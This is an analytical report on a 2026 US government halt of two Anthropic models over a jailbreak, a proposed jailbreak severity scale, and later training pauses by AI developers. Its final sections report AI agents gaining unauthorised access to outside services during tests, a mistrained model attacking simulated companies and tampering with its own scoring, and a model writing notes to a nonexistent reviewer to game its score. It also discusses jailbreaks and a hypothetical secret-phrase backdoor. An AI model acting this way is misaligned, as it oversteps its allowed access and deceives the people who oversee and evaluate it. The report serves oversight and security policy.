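### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the term covers companies incorporated abroad and people inside the United States who are neither citizens nor lawful residents. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

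Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could have blocked internet addresses outside the United States, but this would not have stopped a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa. Anthropic also does not know the identity or citizenship of people who use its models through another company's product.

A developer that can't cut off some users without cutting off the rest has to suspend access for everyone, even when the problem concerns only some of them. It would face the same limit if the concern were a group of stolen accounts, or if only hospitals could safely stay connected. Preparing for this order would have been difficult, since the US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Collecting passports from every user would also be expensive and intrusive. A list of verified organisations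 is more realistic, and Anthropic already had one in Project Glasswing.

Even that list would not have satisfied the order of June 12, because many American technology companies employ foreign engineers. The order of June 26 removed this obstacle by letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A selective halt therefore depends on the wording of the order as well as the developer's controls.

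| Way to restrict access | What it requires | How Anthropic and the government used it |
|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Proof of citizenship or residence for each user | Ordered on June 12, but Anthropic could not do it |
| By organisation | A list of verified customers, and permission for their foreign staff | Mythos 5 returned this way on June 26 |
| By task | A filter that recognises risky requests | Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter on July 1 |
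| By model | A separate switch for each model | Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout |

Restricting tasks might have worked as a temporary measure on June 12. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all requests to examine code for flaws to Opus 4.8 while it trained a better classifier. This crude filter would have blocked a lot of ordinary programming, but people could have kept using Fable 5 for other work. Officials had asked Anthropic to repair the weakness or withdraw the model, so they might have accepted the filter as a first repair.

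In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A customer could make a modest start by listing which employees and contractors use which model.

### What officials feared and how Anthropic replied

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said the administration had turned to export controls reluctantly, after Anthropic refused to repair the weakness or withdraw the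 model.

Officials were also angry about Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the weakness or pause access instead of dismissing it. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a similar source said the company had at first refused to do anything. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

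The government already had doubts about Anthropic's judgement. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off soon after the government asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the episode still damaged trust, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

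Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave users no new capabilities. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested whether eight models could write the demonstration code, and all of them could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The company also said that the government had approved Fable 5 for release.

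Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but some outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders ordinarily ask.

If Anthropic is right, the halt prevented very little harm. In the comparison of p × h with c, h should include only the harm that a halt would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals using the jailbreak would cause $10 million of damage a day, but could cause $9.5 million of it with other models. Withdrawing Fable 5 would then prevent only $500,000 of damage a day.

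The government had a stronger argument about the risk of a future jailbreak than about this one. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep its users from the abilities of Mythos 5, so a universal jailbreak would give anyone an exceptionally powerful hacking tool. There was some evidence that this could happen. On June 9, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that its team had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", according to The Stack. The team had extracted harmful answers within hours, and after two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row.

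It is unclear whether this finding influenced the order. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which is consistent with the institute having made progress towards one. A serious failure was clearly possible, and officials could reasonably worry about a company that seemed relaxed about that risk.

The administration did not apply the same caution to other companies. Helen Toner, who heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, said the government should expect similar weaknesses in models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. An administration official told Axios that those models were not comparable threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. That is a coherent reason to treat Fable 5 differently, but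 it depends on what Fable 5 might do without its safeguards, and Amazon's report showed only what it did when someone got partly past them.

Nobody had agreed in advance what kind of jailbreak would justify a halt. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended written triggers in 2023, though mainly for decisions inside a company. The evidence went from Amazon to Anthropic and also reached the Treasury, through a conversation about another subject. Each recipient had to judge its severity for itself. With a shared trigger, they could at least have argued about whether the evidence met it, and Anthropic's manner would have mattered less.

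### Whether this was a systemic compromise

A systemic compromise requires a shared component, and Fable 5 was one because customers used the same model through Anthropic's own products and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The dispute is about whether the model was compromised, which depends on whether people could still rely on its safeguards.

If every successful jailbreak counts as a compromise, all leading models are always compromised, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists them all. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* makes this objection and argues that this standard would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. But if only a universal jailbreak counts, a developer could ignore a narrow one that unlocks something extremely dangerous, such as help with attacks on power grids.

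A more useful test is whether an attacker gains something they could not easily get elsewhere. On the published evidence, Amazon's finding offers no such gain, so it looks more like a weakness that Anthropic needed to repair than a compromise that required withdrawing the model. But the NSA has not published its analysis, which might contain something worse. After the dispute, Anthropic and several other companies began work on a common severity scale for jailbreaks.

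### Objections from defenders and allies

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from the people who repair software, while attackers could use other models. Demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw can help criminals, but security teams also use them to understand the flaw and test their repairs.

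If GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's report, defenders could also use it for that work, which weakens part of this argument. They lost only what the new models did better, and that loss was probably greatest for Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said only the Mythos models could turn demonstrations into complete, automated attacks, an ability that vetted companies could use to test their own defences.

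The jailbreak was also a poor reason to withdraw Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, but even a perfect jailbreak of Fable 5 would give its user only what Mythos 5 already offered to approved organisations. The government's separate doubts about who was on the Mythos list could justify reviewing the list and suspending individual members, as Anthropic had already done with the telecommunications company.

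Allied governments objected that they had lost a defensive tool without warning. The European Union gained access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

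IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes that the order was aimed at Europe. It argues that officials used export control because it was the only legal tool immediately available, and that the models were just as unavailable in the United States. This is a fair description of the first two weeks. But from June 26, more than 100 American organisations had Mythos 5 back while allied governments were still waiting, which strengthened the complaint of unequal treatment.

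The order also cut off people who could have helped repair the models. The UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating them when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Stack that the British team therefore couldn't help Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried the US government. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the June 26 exemption for them mentioned only Mythos 5. Any order to halt a model should preserve access for the people who have to test and repair it.

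In August, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski published advice for countries in Britain's position. They suggest that governments include the possible loss of leading AI models in national risk registers and procurement terms, and negotiate access guarantees with each other, since a commercial contract could not have prevented this suspension. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) reports that they also see a weakness in relying on openly available Chinese models as a fallback. If the United States restricted those models and asked its allies to do the same, it would control access to both the leading models and the fallback.

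### What the halt cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This is the best available indication of scale, but it does not show how many people used the model or what they lost. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies can have built much on it. Customers could go back to Opus 4.8, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. Withdrawing a model that people had relied on for a year, or every Claude model at once, would have been far more disruptive.

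The lost defensive work is harder to measure. Earlier in June, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), former White House cyber official Camille Stewart Gloster said the halt cut short work at many of the companies with access, which were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She also warned that a blunt restriction could slow repairs and split teams that include foreign engineers. Neither the government nor Anthropic has published a count of the flaws that companies found or repaired late because of the halt.

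One customer, a San Jose company called Legion LegalTech that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the case shows how a restriction on foreigners can affect an American company. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm because it was losing ground to competitors. This is the plaintiff's own account of its losses, and it is hard to reconcile with the model's three days on the market.

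Some of the disruption continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passed them to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had warned in June that any repair would make the model less useful to defenders. Within days of the return, some users also complained of blocked biology questions and more restricted coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

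Anthropic has not said how many more requests the new classifier blocks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with adjusted safeguards on September 1. If, for example, the classifier wrongly diverted an extra 2% of requests from July 1 until then, users would have lost the equivalent of roughly 1.2 days of Fable 5 over those 62 days, compared with 19 days during the halt. The true loss would be smaller, since Opus 4.8 answered the diverted requests. A stricter filter would have to be very inaccurate to disrupt users as much as a complete withdrawal.

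### The conditions for returning

Lutnick's first letter imposed the order "until further notice", without stating what Anthropic had to do to end it. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, a condition that no developer could meet. A US official told the Financial Times that repairing the reported jailbreak could resolve the dispute, which was a much narrower condition. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, but these meetings were partly negotiations over what counted as a repair.

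Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government could choose which organisations used it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public, so its return depended much more on the filter.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This is strong evidence that the classifier fixed the reported weakness, but the figure covers only that technique. Repeated attempts could still succeed. If each had an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors use of the model, so it may notice repeated attempts.

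Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, their judgement of the old safeguards makes the original halt harder to justify. CAISI is independent of Anthropic but belongs to the Commerce Department, which had ordered the halt, so it was less independent than the separate safety board that reviews a paused clinical trial.

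The final conditions also covered future conduct. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

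Anthropic's own list is more specific. It promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. To find problems sooner, it invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These measures could prevent another rushed decision based on a second-hand report, provided Anthropic and the government also agree on which findings justify a halt.

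The new arrangements did not restore all the earlier outside testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access for testing, although similar American organisations had received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's researchers had found a more serious weakness in Fable 5 than the one in Amazon's report.

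## A severity scale for weaknesses shared by every copy of a model

When officials and Anthropic argued about Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. On June 30, Anthropic announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. In early July it published a fuller version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help people attack computer systems.

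Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. Developers therefore need a way to rank jailbreaks so they can decide which to fix first, and governments need one to decide which justify intervention.

### The four axes

Each jailbreak receives a score on four axes.

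| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Scanners, public attack software or weaker models can do the same | The model works at an expert's level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability (this scores zero) | It works on many different ones |
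| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret (this scores zero) | It is public, or almost anyone could find it |

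Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse. Capability gain is how much a weakness lets attackers do beyond their own hacking skill, and ease of weaponization is how little skill with language models they need to exploit it. A one-line prompt that gets a model to explain a textbook attack is very easy to use but gives a professional nothing new. Another technique might take days of careful prompting but produce an attack that few professionals could write.

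Unreliable answers lower the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws in a program and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the three, and the jailbreak was supposed to replace that expert.

Anthropic makes the same comparison with other tools when it decides what Fable 5 should block. It wants to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It would prefer to allow searches for the rest, because finding them helps defenders, who can repair them, more than it helps attackers. For now, the filter's safety margin blocks many of these searches.

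### From four scores to one level

The total of the four scores places the jailbreak in one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

Adding makes sense on a scale like this if each point multiplies the danger by a fixed amount. Suppose, for illustration, that each point doubles it. Three points for capability gain multiply the danger by eight and two points for breadth multiply it by four, so together they multiply it by 32:

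2³ × 2² = 2⁵ = 32

A zero on one axis of such a scale doesn't cancel the points from the others, so a useless jailbreak could score points just for being famous and easy to use. The draft prevents this by stopping the scoring when the capability gain is zero and rating the jailbreak CJS-0. A zero on any other axis does not stop the scoring.

Very different jailbreaks can get the same total. The top score for capability gain is 4, so a technique that gives experts a dangerous new ability but scores 0 on the other three axes would tie with one that scores 1 on all four, though most people would worry more about the first.

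The draft deals with this by treating the total as a minimum. Assessors can set the final level above it but not below it. They might raise the level because a single answer, such as one revealing an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough to need a response even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it because no repair will be ready soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another unrepaired weakness.

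A rule that allows only upward adjustments is sensible when the assessor has a commercial interest in a low rating. But it only prevents the total from being lowered afterward. A developer could still reach a low total by scoring the axes in its own favor, and a zero for capability gain would be enough by itself.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Anthropic's examples of both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on website databases, is rated CJS-0 because ordinary tutorials already contain it.

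### Log4Shell: the same behaviour, two ratings

Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library that a vast number of programs use, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model so that it finds this flaw, and rates the jailbreak's severity at different dates.

We assume that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021. The jailbreak therefore greatly increases what an attacker can do, and its rating is high. If the jailbreak found only this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, but assessors could raise the severity level because the flaw is critical and so much software contains it.

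If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every scanner can already find it. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The same finding would have counted as a capability gain before scanners could detect Log4Shell.

A rating therefore needs a date, and developers should repeat the rating when new models come out. By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would score at or near zero for capability gain, because Anthropic found that several less capable models could produce the same results. The score could be higher if the unpublished government analysis contains something worse.

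This comparison estimates the extra harm fairly, but when several models are weak at once, it also lets each developer point to a rival's weak model as a reason not to hurry. In July, the non-profit FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the tests. If a jailbroken Grok could already carry out some attack, a jailbreak of Fable 5 for the same attack would add little harm. The draft does not settle whether the comparison should include models that an attacker has to jailbreak first.

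### What a rating triggers

Anthropic says it will use the scale to calibrate its response, but it has described that response only for the most severe class. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Once it has confirmed the severity of such a jailbreak, it will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations.

That promise has the same gap as Microsoft's one-hour containment target, because the countdown starts only after someone has made a judgement. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch reports around the clock, so someone should be reading them even on a Saturday night, but there is no stated limit on how long confirming a report's severity may take.

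No level requires the developer to withdraw a model, so two parties could agree that a jailbreak is CJS-4 and still disagree about whether to do so. The scale would have helped in June by giving Amazon, Anthropic and the government the same four questions to answer. But it rates techniques that already work, and officials were also worried about what people might find next. The British testers' "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak would have had no score of its own.

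A developer and a government could turn the scale into a trigger by adding a second condition. For example, they could agree that the developer will restrict the affected tasks as soon as it confirms a CJS-4 jailbreak, and withdraw the model if no filter blocks the technique within 24 hours. The 24-hour limit is illustrative, but agreeing on any limit beforehand would leave less to negotiate during the incident.

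The number of deployments is not an axis either. This is defensible for this kind of jailbreak because an attacker needs access to only one copy of the model to write an attack, so the harm is much the same whether 100 companies use it or 100,000. However, the loss from withdrawing the model does depend on how many companies use it. In the comparison of p × h with c, the level is a rough guide to h but gives almost no information about c, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to halt.

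The number of deployments matters more when a jailbreak harms the companies that use the model. Suppose a customer finds a phrase that gets a shop's support agent to approve any refund, and the phrase works on every shop with the same agent. Nobody learns anything about hacking from it, so it would probably be rated CJS-0. But if 1,000 shops each lost $500 an hour, the total loss would be $500,000 an hour.

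### Trying the scale on stolen keys and altered weights

People facing a shared compromise may be tempted to use this scale, although it was not designed for break-ins. The table applies the scale's axes to the tokens stolen from Drift and to a hypothetical case in which an attacker alters a model's weights so that every copy obeys anyone who types a secret phrase.

| Axis | Drift's stolen tokens | Altered weights |
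|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Hard to score: the thief gains access to databases but no new skill | Possibly zero, if the model can do nothing that other models can't |
| Breadth | One kind of theft, from hundreds of organisations | Every task the model can perform, in every copy |
| Ease of weaponization | High, because a token works much like a password | High for anyone who knows the phrase |
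| Discoverability | Zero, if only the thief has the tokens | Zero, if only the attacker knows the phrase |

Discoverability gives the wrong answer in both cases. Low discoverability is reassuring when only a trusted researcher knows a jailbreak, but not when only a thief has the keys. The rule about capability gain is a bigger problem, because it could rate the altered weights as CJS-0 while an attacker controlled every copy of the model.

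The scale also leaves out the facts that determined the response to the Drift thefts, such as which databases the tokens opened, whether the thief was still active and how quickly someone could revoke the tokens. A company could keep a floor that judgement can only raise, but it would need different axes.

OWASP is developing a broader scoring system, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which was at version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it. It covers poisoned data and manipulated models as well as jailbreaks, and focuses first on the risks of AI agents. Resilient Cyber's author, a founding member of the project, considers it the most natural place for a jailbreak scale too.

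### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a precedent. For nearly two decades, CVSS has scored software flaws from 0 to 10 so that vendors, security teams and regulators can discuss them in the same terms.

The two systems inform different decisions. When a vendor fixes a flaw in software that customers run themselves, each customer has to install the fix, and many use the score to decide what to install first. The developer of a hosted model can fix a jailbreak for everyone at once, so a CJS level is mainly useful to the developer and to governments. The shop can do little with it except ask when the fix will arrive.

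Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The score leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach the affected machine. A later system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. CISA has since stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS and moved to SSVC, a framework that produces a decision instead of a score.

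The jailbreak scale avoids part of this problem. It compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time, and discoverability is a rough guide to how likely attackers are to have the technique. But the scale has no axis for whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Anthropic's example of the worst class, in its June announcement, was a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks. Under the July draft, assessors could only account for active use by raising the level at their discretion.

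Resilient Cyber also argues that the rating should reflect what the jailbroken system can do. The same technique is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live servers without approval than in a customer service chatbot. Only the company running the system knows what it can do, so that company would have to adjust the rating itself. Most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores this way, and Resilient Cyber expects that they won't adjust this rating either.

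SSVC is probably the better template for deciding whether to halt. The case for withdrawing a model is strong if someone is using a CJS-4 jailbreak that no filter can stop, but weak if a filter can stop it today, even though the level may be the same.

### Who does the grading

The most common objection is that developers would be grading their own products. Resilient Cyber compares this to the way some software vendors run their own scoring systems for flaws. It suggests handing the scale to an industry body (OWASP, CoSAI or the Cloud Security Alliance). It warns that otherwise every developer and regulator will invent a separate scale, and companies will have to translate between them.

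AI developers sometimes overrule people who report jailbreaks. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he draws on that work to report that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set the timetable for repairs alone and do not guarantee that they will act. A published scale would help researchers argue for a severity rating, but it would not give anyone the power to settle the dispute.

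The scale might discourage confidential reporting. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while the researcher keeps it confidential, and the maximum once it is public. This reflects a real difference in danger, but a researcher whose report goes unanswered would know that publishing the jailbreak raises its rating. A deadline for the developer's first decision would make publishing less tempting.

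Independent assessors can grade at least some of the axes. FAR.AI tested all four models under identical conditions and expressed the result as a cost to the attacker, which outsiders can compare more easily than a company's own score. Capability gain is harder to measure from outside, because an assessor may need the details of a dangerous technique and access to a model without its safeguards.

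*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the government set hazard levels for AI through NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies. Each level would require certain safeguards, much as biosafety levels do for laboratories, and independent examiners would check companies from the inside. The levels would grade the danger of whole models, so a government would still need a way to rate individual jailbreaks. Officials can also have a stake in the rating, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5.

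By November an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. If developers adopt one common scale, companies will not have to translate between several, but developers will still be grading their own products unless someone else applies the scale.

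## Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic, July to November 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work after finding that their AI agents had acted without authorisation, or to prevent more serious incidents. Most of these pauses affected training, testing or a planned release, while customers kept the models they already had. These were not compromises in the strict sense, because no outsider had broken in, but they show how a developer acts when the same fault appears in many of its own agents.

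A developer pausing a training run is in a much easier position than UnitedHealth was when it disconnected Change Healthcare. The developer owns everything it needs to switch off, it bears most of the losses itself, and nobody needs a fallback. These pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether the same companies would withdraw a model that millions of people were using.

### Six halts in five months

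In July, OpenAI models being tested gained unauthorised access to the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). MacRumors (2026) reports that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and on August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company halted as a result.

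| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (announced August 7) | Tests could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | Internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements; the release slowed | Safety testing | Release came 27 days after the announcement | Stronger protections against harmful use |
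| OpenAI: training (disclosed August 18) | The July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Customer products, smaller training runs, evaluations | Two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring; exact test not disclosed |
| Anthropic: tests and training (disclosed August 31) | The incidents reported on July 30 and August 4 | Hacking tests of unreleased models; higher-risk reinforcement learning | Customer products, lower-risk training | Several weeks for most of the training; exact dates not disclosed | Real-time blocking, better isolation, commitments from outside testers |
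| OpenAI: most capable models (reported in late September) | Not disclosed; the company was reviewing many incidents | Training of those models | Not disclosed | Open-ended | "Stronger safeguards", not defined |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra (September 28) | Poor results in alignment tests | A release planned for October | Work on future models | Permanent | None |
| Anthropic: next model (announced November 30) | A decision to require higher standards, without an incident | The first stage of training | Research and existing products | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment by January |

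In their announcements, the companies mostly wrote "we" and did not name the person or committee that decided to pause. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a researcher who noticed a problem could have stopped the work, as a Toyota worker can stop the production line, or would have had to persuade the chief executive first.

### OpenAI's training pause and its automatic successor

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, trial-and-error training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to attack and strengthen its own research environments and extend its monitoring. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company's explanation that its standards "must stay ahead" of the risks of developing and testing more capable models.

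OpenAI restarted in stages, with smaller runs first and the largest planned run still on hold. This order is sensible because a small run can reveal a failed repair while less is at stake. The company also published a list of the work it had done, but the list didn't include a result that the work had to achieve before the largest run could start.

The lasting change was a written trigger for pausing work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that new monitoring tools alert OpenAI's safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that window, the tools pause the activity automatically. Unlike most response plans, this one stops work unless someone decides it can continue, so an unavailable executive or a long argument can't delay the pause.

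A rule like this works especially well against a common cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fault sets off alerts in 300 training runs at once, and that ten people on duty can each resolve three alerts in half an hour. They resolve 30, and the other 270 runs pause without anyone having to recognise that the alerts share a cause. A faulty monitor would also pause 270 runs, but the developer would lose some time and computing power. The same rule in a hospital's note-taking tool would need a fallback.

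OpenAI acted on much weaker evidence with GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements because its tests had not ruled out critical hacking abilities, though they had not shown that the model had them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra did reach the critical level, which means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it on September 3 with stronger protections. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received it first, and that only a small group of trusted testers received its most powerful hacking abilities. OpenAI had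 not announced an earlier release date, so the 27 days between the two announcements are only a rough guide to the delay.

### Anthropic and the faults that every copy inherits

Anthropic's account explains how one mistake can affect many agents. During reinforcement learning, a model is trained in thousands of environments, each with a task and a way of scoring the result. If the model can score highly by cheating, it may learn to cheat, and every copy of the finished model will have the same tendency. Training environments are therefore a component shared by all of the model's deployments, although customers never see them.

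To measure the effect, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. It then ran the model through simulated security tests based partly on the summer's incidents, with another model simulating every outside system. The mistrained model attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training behaved less badly, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

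The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can cause such behaviour, but weaker evidence that they caused the July incidents, because it concentrated flaws that would normally be scattered through a much larger mix. Anthropic presents the connection as a hypothesis and says only that the incidents were "at least partially" related.

The company had already halted training work twice in 2026 for the same reason. In February it noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, apparently to get a higher score. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned the habit. This worked because staff could tell roughly when the behaviour had begun, which customers of a hosted model usually can't.

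In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It was producing environments faster than it could check them, and it had found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments. Each of these needed a fix and a new certificate before it could be used in another run.

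The restart condition was clear, but it depended on the people applying it. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Software can produce warnings at almost any rate, and a tired reviewer with a backlog has a reason to dismiss them.

Also in April, Anthropic began a separate, company-wide effort to strengthen its defences against attack. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, stopped developing most new features, and gave each team strict criteria to meet before it could return to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic later concluded that it had overlooked tests of unreleased models in this effort, especially tests run by outside organisations, which is where the July incidents happened.

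After the July incidents, it paused the outside hacking tests, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped the higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built software that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test, ends the task, and alerts a person. It also moved risky tests to better-isolated systems.

By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review, and others pending an improved version of the blocking software. Restarting each part when its own protection is ready prevents the slowest repair from delaying the rest.

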